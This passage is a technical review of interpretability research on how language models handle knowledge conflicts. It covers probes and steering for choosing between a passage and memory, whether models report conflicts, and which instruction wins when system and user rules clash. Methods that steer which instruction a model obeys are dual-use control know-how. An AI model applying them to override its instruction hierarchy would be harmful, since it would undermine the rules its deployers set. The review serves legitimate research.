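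The first probe detects a conflict signal, which is present when the passage and the model's memory disagree. The second probe's inputs all contain such a conflict, and it detects what can be called a source-selection signal, which predicts whether the model will follow the passage or its memory.

Zhao and colleagues infer from the order of the peaks that the model detects the conflict first and then decides. But they did not intervene on either signal, so the order is only suggestive. The first probe is also confounded, because the model gives its stored answer when the passage agrees with memory and often gives another when it disagrees. The probe may therefore be partly detecting that the model is about to depart from its stored answer. A cleaner comparison would be between agreeing passages and only those contradicting passages that the model resisted, since the model would give its stored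 answer in both cases and only the conflict would differ.

### SpARE: steering the choice of source

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, turned the source-selection signal into a method of control called SpARE. It edits SAE features at the last token of the prompt:

1. Run the model on prompts with a contradicting passage and sort them by whether the answer came from the passage or from memory.
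2. Compute the average strength of every SAE feature in each group.
3. Rank the features by mutual information with the choice, which measures how much a feature's strength reveals about the coming answer, and keep the top few.
4. Label each of these a context feature or a memory feature, according to the group in which it is stronger. Record its average strength in that group, Cᵢ for context features and Mᵢ for memory features.
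5. To steer a new prompt towards memory, weaken the context features and strengthen the memory features.

If fᵢ is a feature's current strength and dᵢ its direction, the last step is

removeᵢ = min(fᵢ, Cᵢ) for context features

addᵢ = max(Mᵢ − fᵢ, 0) for memory features

h′ = h + α (Σ addᵢdᵢ − Σ removeᵢdᵢ)

To steer towards memory with α at 1, the method subtracts 2 from a context feature whose activation is 3 and whose average is 2, and adds 1.5 to a memory feature whose activation is 0.5 and whose average is 2. Unless α is above 1, it never subtracts more than a feature's current activation or raises a feature above its average. To steer towards the passage, it subtracts from memory features and adds to context features.

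The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the intended source on NQSwap, a set of questions with altered passages. Activation addition is ordinary steering with a difference vector, and contrastive decoding compares the model's predictions with and without the passage.

| Method | Llama3-8B, to memory | Llama3-8B, to passage | Gemma2-9B, to memory | Gemma2-9B, to passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
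| No control | 26.6 | 42.7 | 26.3 | 46.0 |
| Activation addition | 37.9 | 51.9 | 27.7 | 46.9 |
| Contrastive decoding | 33.7 | 65.7 | 41.2 | 63.1 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 43.7 | 73.4 | 43.1 | 70.2 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 77.7 | 44.1 | 73.8 |

SpARE easily beats the other internal method but beats worked examples by only 1 to 4 points. It edits under 0.05% of Gemma's features in six layers. The edit can steer the model toward either the supplied text or its stored knowledge, so these features help determine which source the model follows.

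An ablation by Zhao and colleagues gave a less clear result. When they removed the features of the unwanted source and added nothing, accuracy fell to zero for both answers. They interpret this as a sign that the edit removes the original behaviour. But a model that gives neither answer has not switched sources, and it may have lost the ability to answer.

They also ran the conflict probe again after steering. Steering Llama3-8B towards memory at layer 15 immediately made the conflict harder to detect, and steering it towards the passage made the conflict easier to detect. The prompts were the same, so the sources disagreed as much as before. Either the conflict and source-selection signals share features, or the conflict probe partly detects which answer is coming. SpARE is designed to change source selection and shifts the conflict reading as a side effect, so it can't show what the conflict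 signal does on its own.

### A preference for the passage, with or without conflict

If steering a model towards one source works through conflict, a steering vector built without any conflict should fail. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*. They compared a question on its own with the same question after a false passage, using only items where the passage had changed the model's answer. The difference in average activations gave a single direction that could steer four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards either the passage or stored knowledge. In Gemma-2-9B, steering towards stored knowledge raised the share of stored answers on NQ-Swap from 32.8% to 80.9%.

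They then built two more directions in the same way, one from passages that agreed with the stored answer and one from irrelevant passages. On a dataset called ParaConflict, the original direction raised the share of stored answers from 15.9% to 86.5%. The direction from agreeing passages raised it to 72.6% and the one from irrelevant passages to 74.0%, so directions built without conflicting passages produced about four-fifths of the gain. When they steered towards the passage instead, the original direction raised the share of answers taken from the text from 81.7% to 96.5%, while the other two barely changed it.

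Lou and colleagues conclude that the direction contains more than general sensitivity to context. That seems right, but the extra part isn't necessarily a conflict signal. Only the false passages had made the model change its answer, so the extra part could equally be the decision to follow the text. Overall, they interpret the direction as a preference for supplied information, not a mechanism specific to factual conflicts. Consistent with this, it also improved scores on tasks where the prompt doesn't always contradict stored knowledge, such as finding facts in long conversations.

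In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered one feature at a time from the set that SpARE would select. In Gemma-2-9B, most features had little effect, but a few each changed more answers than steering the whole set at once. In one layer, the most effective feature ranked low on mutual information, another case in which the best predictor of a behaviour was not its main cause.

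Their method, KPI, finds features that many others feed into. It strengthens each candidate feature in turn and records the five features whose activity rises most in that layer and in each later one. The features recorded most often are the key features. KPI then finds the layer whose key feature works best when steered alone, and steers the key features in that layer and all earlier ones. In Gemma, this meant steering eight features.

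On prompts where Gemma had kept its stored answer despite the passage, steering with KPI made it switch more often than steering with SpARE did. KPI succeeded on 79% of such prompts in NQ-Swap, compared with 70% for SpARE, and on 76% in a second dataset, compared with 43%. In two Llama models, KPI's advantage over SpARE was 2 to 8 percentage points. KPI also caused fewer errors on NQ-Swap prompts without a conflict. Gemma had answered all of these correctly before steering, and its accuracy was 99% with KPI and 77% with SpARE.

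The steering may work by directing attention to the passage, since strengthening a key feature made most heads in a later layer attend more to the answer's tokens there. This mechanism does not require the model to represent that the passage and its memory disagree. It would also explain why KPI does so little harm when there is no conflict, since attending more closely to a passage that agrees with memory leaves the answer unchanged. Zhang and colleagues manipulated only the model's choice of source, and only towards the passage. They also set the steering strength as a multiple of each feature's largest recorded activation, which may be well above its usual level.

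### Two facts in one memory

Intra-memory conflict is harder to set up, because there is no passage to swap. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created the conflict through training. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave half of them a second biography that differed in one fact, such as the person's university. They trained one copy of a model on all the biographies and a clean copy on only the first biography of each person. A prompt such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" then has two competing answers in the first copy but only one in the clean copy.

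Applying the output matrix to earlier layers shows what the model would predict if it stopped there, and so when the competition starts. In GPT-2 XL, both copies grew steadily more certain until layer 40 of 48. After that, the clean copy kept growing more certain, while the conflicted copy became less certain. The three other models also showed the split only in their last few layers. Zhao and colleagues could detect a contradicting passage much earlier in the network, although they used a different measure. Uncertainty about the next word rises when there are two strong candidates, and this need not mean that anything in the network represents the disagreement.

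The main experiment used cross-model activation patching, in which the researchers gave both copies the same prompt and moved the output of selected attention heads from the clean copy into the conflicted one. Activation patching normally takes the replacement activations from another prompt, for example about a different person who went to the desired university, which also carries over information about that person. The researchers used only cases in which the conflicted copy gave the fact from the second biography, and counted how often the patch flipped the answer to the other fact. They repeated the experiment with conflicting facts about real people and events, trained into the models in the same way.

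| Model | Best single layer, fictional | Best single layer, real | 30 chosen heads, fictional | 30 chosen heads, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21% | 14% | 68% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 62% | 43% | 81% | 53% |
| OPT-2.7B | 67% | 30% | 98% | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59% | 27% | 92% | 35% |

These rates show where the models retrieve their answers. They do not show that a conflict signal influences those answers, because the clean copy has learned only one of the two facts, and patching its activations into the conflicted copy supplies that fact as well as removing the conflict.

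Pham and colleagues looked for heads that deal with conflict in general. They selected the heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of all cases and patched only those. The patch flipped between 5% and 52% of answers about fictional people, depending on the model, and between 3% and 29% of answers about real subjects. The researchers propose that separate circuits retrieve each fact and that the stronger one wins. In support of this, when they switched off only the heads that favoured the winning fact and not its rival, the models gave the rival answer in 67% to 99% of the fictional cases. This kind of competition doesn't require a component that detects the conflict. However, the search for shared heads was coarse and left out the MLP blocks, where models are thought to store many facts.

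### Misleading code and contradictory images

The experiments so far all concern short factual answers. Code allows a different test, because running it shows which source is right. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions. In the first, the function's name and comments match the code. In the second, a small edit makes a name or comment wrong, for instance by changing "even" to "odd". In the third, the edit changes the code instead. The code, names and comments are all in the prompt, but the choice resembles the one between a passage and memory, since the model can work out the answer from the code or trust a plausible name or comment.

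The accuracy of CodeLlama-7B-Python, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at predicting a function's output fell by an average of 39.7 points when the function's name and code disagreed. Many of the wrong answers were the ones the misleading text implied. The models made the same mistake when they wrote tests for the functions, and some tests used inputs on which the code and the description happened to agree, so they passed without exposing the problem.

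The researchers then patched the residual stream between matched versions, one token position and layer at a time. They measured how much of the difference in the models' preference between the two outputs each patch reproduced. Patching the edited word around layer 2 reproduced all of it, and so did patching the last token around layers 23 to 26. Both results are unsurprising because these patches practically replace the word and the answer, respectively. Patching a few other tokens around layers 10 and 11, such as the 0 in a test for even numbers, reproduced about half of the difference, which is more informative. The typical run had only one such token. The figure of one half is somewhat inflated because the researchers counted only tokens above a threshold of 0.3.

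This shows a route from the misleading word to the answer. It does not isolate a conflict signal, since each patch also changes what the comment or the code means. A fourth version of each function would help, one in which both the name and the code say "odd". With the name given first and the code second, the researchers could then compute

conflict = [h(even, odd) + h(odd, even) − h(even, even) − h(odd, odd)] / 2

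Each name and each piece of code is added once and subtracted once, so their separate contributions cancel. The model's answers also cancel if it consistently follows one of the two sources. The remainder depends on the mismatch, and this is the part to amplify or remove.

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) again found conflict easy to decode, this time in models that reason at length about images. It tested three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters on problems in which two of three sources (the image, the text and general knowledge) contradicted each other. Another language model labelled the stretches of reasoning in which a conflict was active. Linear probes identified these stretches with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 when each stretch was scored by its highest-scoring token. The probes were less reliable on single tokens,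 and one version missed 47% of the tokens in conflict. The signal was strongest around layer 20 in the 7-billion-parameter models and layer 39 in the largest. Because the labels came from the written reasoning, a probe may partly detect what the model is writing about the conflict.

Tang and colleagues tried to steer the models towards a chosen source, and found it much easier to reinforce the source that was right in their benchmark than to enforce the wrong one. They also used the conflict probe itself. At each step, it estimated for every likely next token w the probability P(w) that the model would be free of conflict after writing it, and the method then favoured the tokens with high estimates:

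new p(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(αP(w))

This method reduced obvious errors by about 30%. In R1-Onevision-7B, the rate of conflict between image and text fell from 0.10 to 0.02, although conflict between text and general knowledge stayed at 0.15. Of the methods described so far, this one uses a conflict signal most directly. But the probe's reading affects the output only because the researchers connected it to the choice of tokens, so the result shows that an outside controller can use the signal without showing that the model does.

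### Attempts to change the conflict signal itself

None of these experiments on stored facts, code or images ablated a conflict signal without also intervening on the choice of source. A few others come closer to doing this. For example, *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) derives a vector from the contrast between conflicting and consistent inputs and injects it while the model generates text. This can show whether the signal is sufficient, but not whether it is necessary.

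*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt tells the model whether to side with the user or with its own knowledge when they differ. The researchers then raised the measured level of conflict by injecting a weak version of a rival belief, such as "New York" where the model would say "Paris". The answer flipped in 10.3% of cases when the instruction favoured the rival answer and in 1.4% when the instruction opposed it. They conclude that a stronger conflict signal makes the model defer to the instruction. A simpler explanation is that an instruction favouring the rival answer had already made that answer more likely, so the same small push was more often enough to flip the output. The injection also carries the content of the rival answer, so it changes more than the level of conflict.

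The only real ablation comes from a Stroop task rather than factual questions. The task is to name the ink colour of a printed colour word, which may differ from the colour the word names. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports on a model that answered two such items in a row. A group of SAE features in layers 24 and 25 was more active when the first item had also been a mismatch. Removing these features raised errors on mismatched second items from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first item had matched, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when it hadn't. It hardly affected items in which word and ink agreed.

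We would expect that pattern if the model needed a conflict signal to avoid answering with the written word. But a model that had only lost the ability to name ink colours would show it too, because it could still get the matching items right by reading the word. The features were also active in many unrelated contexts, and after the ablation the model sometimes wrote "ink" over and over instead of a colour. Asking for the ink colour of shapes or meaningless strings, where no word competes, could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model still named those colours correctly without the features, its errors on mismatched words would be much stronger evidence that it had been using a conflict signal.

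## Does a model that registers a conflict report it or resolve it as instructed?

When two supplied documents disagree, a model can register the disagreement, pick one document to answer from, and tell the reader that the documents differ. In principle, it could do any of these without the others. In the Pokémon example, Qwen 0.8B picked one date and did not mention the other. Assefa and Cho looked for separate internal signals for picking a document and for reporting the disagreement, and steered both.

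### Choosing between two documents

Assefa and Cho took their questions from FaithEval, a benchmark in which two passages give incompatible answers to the same question. The first passage always contains the original answer and the second an altered one, so a signal that separates the two passages' answers could be separating true answers from false ones. They therefore ran each question with the passages in both orders. They also asked the questions without any passages, and the model gave neither answer on 1,131 of 1,386 usable items.

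Their source-choice direction is the difference between the model's average activations when it answered from one passage and when it answered from the other, measured over the answer tokens. It worked best at layer 13 of 24. The reading was high when the answer came from the second passage in the prompt, both in the original order (AUROC 0.993) and after the swap (0.997), so the direction was not detecting truth.

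The signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt and at the start of the reply, which raises the worry that it only reflects words the model is already writing. Steering helps to settle this. Assefa and Cho changed the activations to

h → h + δ · RMS(h) · v

where v is the direction scaled to unit length, RMS(h) is the typical size of one coordinate of h, and δ sets the dose. If h has a thousand coordinates, a δ of 3 adds a vector about a tenth as long as h. The edit started 32 tokens before the end of the prompt, when no part of the answer existed yet. The test used 100 questions in both orders, or 200 rows.

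| Steering | Answers from document 2 | Switches in the expected direction | Switches the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | – | – |
| δ = +3 | 74.7% | 41 | 1 |
| δ = −3 | 32.2% | 35 | 1 |
| Random vector | 51.0% to 52.3% | – | – |

The percentages for steered runs leave out replies that could not be matched to a single document. A label override can't explain the result, because the competing names and dates differed on every question, so no single word would always favour document 2. The direction affects which document the model answers from. But most answers still came from the same document after steering, and Assefa and Cho don't compare the steering strength with the natural gap between the two groups of answers, so it is unclear how much the model's choice normally depends on this direction.

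In Gemma 3 1B, a similar direction at layer 12 predicted the chosen document almost as well (AUROC 0.980), but steering with it had much less effect. It changed the chosen document in 28 of 960 runs, compared with 2 for a random vector, and 27 of the 28 changes went the expected way. The listed dose was only 0.05, which may partly explain the weak effect. Steering also altered the text of 83 replies, so most of its effects were unrelated to the choice of document.

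### Neurons that write to the direction

Assefa and Cho then looked for the components that put this signal into the residual stream. They scored each neuron in the MLP blocks by its share of the block's output while the model wrote its answer, and trained a classifier to predict the chosen document from as few neurons as possible. The classifier used about 156 neurons, mostly in layers 11 to 14. These neurons respond more strongly when two documents contradict each other.

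A neuron can predict the choice without contributing to the direction. To check, the researchers calculated how far each neuron's output moves the residual stream along v:

write = z (w · v)

Here z is the neuron's activation and w is the fixed vector it writes. The sum of these contributions over the selected neurons in the layers before the readout separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.934. Random sets of neurons from the same layers averaged 0.536, although 2 of the 100 did as well as the selected set.

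The evidence that these neurons respond to conflict comes from 100 questions. The model saw either the contradicting passages or a control: two copies of one passage, a passage with its paraphrase, or a single passage. The neurons' combined signal was stronger under contradiction than in any control, and it did not differ significantly between the copied and single passages. The gap remained on 55 questions where the model's answer from memory matched neither passage.

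These controls rule out prompt length and the number of documents as explanations, but they don't isolate conflict detection. When the two passages are identical, the model doesn't have to choose between sources, so a signal that tracked only source choice would also be weaker.

The causal evidence is weaker for the neurons than for the direction. When Assefa and Cho subtracted or rescaled the sparse signal in an early test, the model's behavior barely changed. In a follow-up on 30 items, they applied the output matrix at each layer and found that a preference for one answer's first token typically emerged around layer 4 or 5, while the neurons' signal emerged around layer 11. The edits may have had little effect because the neurons were passing on a preference that had begun to form in earlier layers.

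A larger model can also register a conflict between documents without handling it well. According to *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct distinguish most types of conflicting evidence from consistent evidence with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and late layers. Yet in summaries of documents about different people or things that share a name, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured influence on the summary.

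The steering vector in that study runs from the average activation for all the documents together towards the average for each document alone, and is meant to correct the bias towards the first document. It does not come from comparing conflicting prompts with consistent ones. Adding it raised accuracy on conflicts between dated claims from 19.5% to 38.7%. A vector that made the model rely more on supplied text in general raised it to 34.7%, so correcting the order bias may explain only a small part of the gain. Whatever explains the gain, the intervention helped the model resolve conflicts without amplifying the signal that detects them.

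### Telling the reader about the disagreement

Assefa and Cho asked Qwen 1,500 questions and told it to describe any disagreement between the documents before answering. Another language model labelled 35.3% of the replies as acknowledging the conflict. These included 22.4% of all replies that took no side and 12.9% that still favoured one document. In a separate check with an ordinary prompt, 10.9% of replies acknowledged the conflict, so the instruction helped, but most replies still did not mention it.

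The best signal for disclosure was at layer 17, on the last token before the reply began. It separated acknowledgements from one-sided answers with an AUROC of 0.767, making it much less accurate than the source-choice signal. The AUROC was 0.855 for replies that took no side, but only 0.615 for replies that named the conflict and then leaned towards one document. So the signal may have as much to do with declining to choose as with mentioning the conflict.

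The researchers used it to steer the model on 109 questions. The model had answered all of them one-sidedly despite the instruction, and it could not produce either answer from memory.

| Intervention | Replies that acknowledged the conflict |
|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0 of 109 |
| Layer 17, δ = 6 | 20 of 109 |
| Layer 17, δ = 8 | 29 of 109 |
| Layer 17, δ = 10, and layer 23, δ = 12 | 46 of 109 |

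The first row is zero because the researchers selected questions the model had failed. The second direction, at layer 23, separates non-committal replies from replies that settle on an answer. Combining the two directions worked best, but the table doesn't show how much the second one contributed. The combination also used a higher dose at layer 17, and it was the best of the combinations tried. With it, 56 replies were still one-sided.

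On the Pokémon question, the steered model wrote that Document 1 gave 1996 and Document 2 gave 1989, and that the context alone could not settle the question. Steering towards a stock phrase would not by itself supply the right dates. But the researchers tested the steering only on documents that disagreed. Yuan and Vlachos's contradiction vector looked perfect until they applied it to consistent statements. Without a similar test on agreeing documents, we can't tell whether disclosure steering makes Qwen report real conflicts or makes it more inclined to claim conflicts whether or not they exist.

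Assefa and Cho conclude that choosing a source and reporting a conflict depend on different internal states. The layers and timing support this conclusion. Disclosure is most readable at layer 17, before the reply starts, while source choice is most readable at layer 13, as the answer appears. Gemma has a similar pattern, with disclosure at layer 17 and source choice at layer 12. Some replies also name a conflict and then pick a side, so reporting does not prevent choosing.

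But different peak positions don't prove that the states are independent, and the layer 23 direction explicitly concerns whether the model commits to an answer. A direct test would steer source choice and count how often the model acknowledges the conflict, then steer the model towards disclosing the conflict while still picking a side and count how often it switches documents. Assefa and Cho report neither test. They also steered disclosure only in Qwen. They showed that disclosure can be predicted in Gemma, a second small model, but didn't test whether the same intervention works there.

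### Models that name a conflict only when asked

Models of other sizes also often fail to report conflicts they can detect. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added contradictory requirements to ordinary requests, such as an email of exactly five sentences that must also have at least ten. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored an F1 of 87.3% when asked whether each request in a mixture of conflicting and conflict-free ones contained a conflict. Given the conflicting requests without that question, it alerted the user in 45% of cases. GPT-4o, which also detected conflicts well, went ahead without a warning in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts.

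Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found the same gap for roles in *Silent Arbitration*. They told five models to adopt two opposed personas with equal authority, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser, and then asked for advice on decisions such as whether to bet a day's income on a horse race. Half of the replies mentioned no tension between the roles, and only 7% stated that the model could not satisfy both. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models raised a conflict 96% of the time. However, all eight pairs of roles were opposed, so a model that reports a conflict between any two roles, even compatible ones, would also score well on the direct question. The study by He and colleagues avoids this problem by including conflict-free requests.

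Lee and colleagues also found that when the model did not mention the conflict, it often took a side. In 45% of replies the model followed one persona and ignored the other, and 35% of the replies labelled as compromises still favoured one persona.

A direct question may make a model compute something it would not otherwise compute, so these results show that the models could find the conflict, but not that a conflict signal was present during the ordinary task. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) trace part of the route from detection to an explicit report. They gave Qwen3-32B a list of characters, each with one trait, and asked whether any neighbours had opposite traits. None did. While the model processes one character, its activations also carry the previous character's trait, in a different direction from the current character's trait.

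The researchers changed that stored trait to the opposite of the current character's. For example, at the word "cool" in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", they removed the direction for a tall predecessor and added the one for an uncool predecessor. This raised the score for "yes, there is a conflict", and the reverse edit lowered it. The edit worked at the input to the MLP blocks but not on the information that attention heads retrieve later, which suggests the MLP blocks compare the two traits.

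Bogdan and Lindsey edited the inputs to the comparison and left the model to compute the conflict itself. They avoided patching in activations from a list that contained a real conflict, because those would have included the finished conflict representation. The result is good evidence that a conflict computed inside the model can affect its answer. But the question was about conflict, so reporting it was the whole task. The experiment doesn't explain why models often leave the conflict out when they have another task to do.

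### When the system and the user disagree

Instructions often have an official ranking, which documents usually lack. Developers put standing rules in a system message, and these are supposed to take precedence over a conflicting request from the user. A model could therefore notice a conflict, mention it and still resolve it wrongly.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of incompatible formatting rules. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned the conflict in 15.9% of replies. Even in those replies, it followed the system message's rule only 20.4% of the time, the user's rule 50.3% of the time, and neither rule the rest of the time. GPT-4o mentioned the conflict in 12.0% of replies, but in those it almost never followed the user's rule instead of the system message's.

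*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 conflicts over language, format, tone and wording. Without a conflict, every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time. With one, the rate of following the system message ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96%. To isolate the effect of the system message, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message, in the same order. The last column below shows the difference between the two arrangements. A positive number means that the model followed an instruction more often when it was in the system message.

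| Model | Replies that comment on the conflict | Effect of the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 34.3% | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.2% | +0.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.3% | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9% | −0.29 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.1% | +0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 1.0% | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% | −0.15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.3% | +0.20 |

How often a model mentions a conflict has no clear relation to how closely it follows the instruction hierarchy. Gemma-4-31B gave the system message the most weight and rarely mentioned a conflict. Gemma-3-27B mentioned conflicts most often, but the system message had almost no effect on it because the model's prompt format has no separate system role and places the system text in the user's turn.

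### A vector for precedence

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tested whether Llama-3.1-8B had an internal signal for which instruction it would follow, despite its failure to obey the system message. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted this with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. However, a classifier with no access to the model's internals reached 0.80 when given only the type of conflict, the phrasing and which instruction was in the system message.

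The probe predicts how the model will resolve a conflict. It does not detect whether a conflict is present, since every prompt in this test contained one. Zhao and colleagues found a similar signal for whether a model will use a passage or its memory.

For steering, the researchers used four of the 41 conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word. They trained a separate probe for each at layer 12, averaged the four probe directions, and added the average to the model's activations as it generated its reply. They counted only coherent replies, because one setting had scored 27.6% on compliance even though 98.3% of its output was repetitive loops.

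The averaged vector raised compliance with the system message from 0.132 to 0.530. At a lower dose, compliance was 0.395 with the averaged vector and 0.11 to 0.26 with the four separate probes. Averaging may help because the parts specific to each conflict tend to cancel, which leaves more of what the probes share.

The researchers ran each conflict both ways round, swapping which instruction the system message gave. For lists and greetings, steering worked in both arrangements. The same vector led the model to use bullets when the system message asked for bullets, and numbers when it asked for numbers. A vector that only pushed the model towards one format could not do both, so in these cases the vector seems to affect which instruction takes precedence.

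The evidence from the other two conflicts is weaker. The vector made Llama write plain text when the system message asked for it, but didn't make Llama write JSON when the system message asked for that. A vector that simply pushed Llama towards plain text would have the same result. Steering also worked in only one arrangement of the tense conflict, and the automatic check for tense was flawed because it counted any reply without past-tense verbs as present tense, including one written in the future tense.

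Steering also seems to have made replies incoherent most often in the arrangements where it worked best. Six of the eight arrangements scored above 0.65, and the scores reported for four of them imply an average of at least 0.59 across all eight. The overall figure of 0.530 pools the coherent replies, so it can be lower than that average only if the successful arrangements lost more of their replies to the coherence check.

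### Why the best detector steered poorly

The vector that best separated the two outcomes on these four conflicts raised compliance only to 0.156, and it caused refusals and repetition. The way it was calculated suggests a reason:

v = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the average activation when the system wins, μ₂ is the average when the user wins, and Σ describes how activations vary among prompts with the same outcome. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to coordinates that vary little.

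Suppose that there are two independent coordinates. When the system wins instead of the user, the first rises by 4 and the second by 0.2. Within each outcome, the first has a standard deviation of 4 and the second of 0.1. Dividing each difference by the variance gives

v = (4 / 16, 0.2 / 0.01) = (0.25, 20)

The second coordinate distinguishes the two outcomes more reliably, because it shifts by two standard deviations between them, while the first shifts by only one. The detector therefore relies almost entirely on the second coordinate. But most of the change between the outcomes is in the first coordinate, which steering along v hardly moves. If later layers respond mainly to the first coordinate, steering with the best detector will do little to change the outcome.

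On this account, the plain difference μ₁ − μ₂ should steer better, even though it was the least accurate of the three probes across the full benchmark, with a peak balanced accuracy of 0.81. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not include it in their steering comparison. They also steered only Llama-3.1-8B, and only on conflicts they had used to build the vector. They could predict the winner in Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b too, but steering might not work in those models.

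### Steering that ignores who gave the instruction

An earlier attempt on the same Llama model, Zeng's *Who is In Charge?* (2025), was less successful. Zeng trained probes to predict whether the model would obey the system's constraint, the user's or neither. The probes' accuracy rose steeply in the early layers and levelled off around layer 10, with an AUROC above 0.89. Zeng describes this as an early encoding of the conflict, but again every prompt contained a conflict and the probes predicted the outcome.

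A second measure comes closer to detection. Zeng calculated how much each instruction's tokens contributed, through the attention heads, to the score of the first word of the reply. In 25.61% of system-user conflicts, one instruction raised that score and the other lowered it. (The conference abstract of *Who is In Charge?* gives 17%.) Zeng counts these as detected conflicts, and the model followed the system's instruction in only about 11% of them. When the prompt instead presented one instruction as the view of a majority, the model followed the majority's instruction in about 72% of detected conflicts. Yet two instructions can push a score in opposite directions even if nothing in the model represents the conflict between them.

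Zeng's steering vector was the average activation for the majority prompts minus the average for the system-user prompts. It was meant to give system messages the same influence as majority opinion. In one case, the system message asked for the word "like" at least ten times and the user asked for it fewer than two times. The steered model used it 20 times. With the instructions swapped, it used the word 339 times. Zeng concludes that the vector amplifies instruction-following regardless of role.

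That may be too generous. An output that repeats one phrase hundreds of times is better evidence of a breakdown than of compliance. Random vectors also changed how well the model met some constraints. The two sets of prompts differed in layout as well as authority, because the majority prompts put both instructions in the user's message, so the vector may carry information about layout. These were also individual case studies, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues' results are more systematic.

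Steering can take account of an instruction's source if the researcher identifies that source. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads in which the user's instruction contributed more to the next word than the system's did. In those heads, they enlarged the vectors from the system's instruction and shrank the ones from the user's. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the system message rose from 6.8% to 83.5% on simple prompts.

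This effect is much larger than the precedence vector's, although on a different set of conflicts. It shows that the model had the system's instruction available and could carry it out. But the researchers mark the two instructions in advance, so the method doesn't use the model's own representation of the conflict or of which instruction should take priority. Like SpARE, it changes the outcome without showing what the conflict signal does.

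### What removing detection alone would add

Choosing a side and reporting a conflict are at least partly separable. Models often pick a side without mentioning the conflict, and sometimes describe it and then pick a side anyway. Interventions on source choice and on precedence work in some settings, and steering toward disclosure works some of the time in one small model. It remains unclear whether detecting a conflict is a separate step. Bogdan and Lindsey changed what the model had to compare, the other experiments steered a choice or a report, and none removed only a conflict signal.

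Assefa and Cho already have most of what such an experiment needs. Their control set includes the contradicting passages in both orders, and two copies of each passage. Averaged over many questions, the subtraction suggested earlier for misleading code would cancel the content of each passage and give a conflict direction. If they took the activations before the reply began, and balanced the questions by whether the model then followed the first or the second passage, most of the signal for which source it chooses would cancel too.

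They could then remove this direction on prompts where Qwen does acknowledge the conflict. Their existing disclosure experiment started from prompts where it did not, so acknowledgements could only increase. If acknowledgements fell but the model kept answering from the same documents, detection would be affecting the report but not the choice of document. If that choice also changed, and by more than it did after removing a random direction, detection would be affecting both. If neither changed, the model might not use the signal at that point, or it might have the same information elsewhere.

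For conflicts between instructions, Gemma-4-31B would be a better subject than Llama-3.1-8B, because Gemma usually follows the system message and Llama does so too rarely to leave much room for a drop. If Gemma has to detect a conflict to apply the hierarchy, then removing the conflict signal should make it follow the system message less often when the user's instruction conflicts with it, but just as often when there is no conflict.

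## Does failing to recognise a name make a model decline to answer?

In the conflicts covered so far, the model has two candidate answers, but it has none when asked about an unfamiliar name. Invented names test this case most cleanly. Norlandia does not exist, so a model asked for its capital has nothing to recall, and any city it names is made up. The model should decline to answer, and it is easy to see whether it does. If it uses an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar, strengthening that signal should make it decline more often, and removing it should make it invent more answers.

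Two experiments on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B seem to disagree about this. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, amplified one SAE feature and the model declined almost every question. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, amplified another feature up to 50 times and saw no change in refusals. (Refusal here means declining for lack of knowledge, not for safety.)

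### Finding a feature for unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested the model on facts about each, such as a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. The labels are rough, because a model can guess a city's country from the sound of its name, or recognise a song but get its album wrong.

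They then recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each name, and gave every feature a separation score:

score = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

A feature active on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known ones scores 0.6, the difference between the two. They calculated this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked features by the lowest of their four scores. A feature that scored 0.9 on films but 0.1 on cities would therefore rank below one that scored 0.4 on everything. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of tokens in random text. They found a feature for known names by reversing the subtraction.

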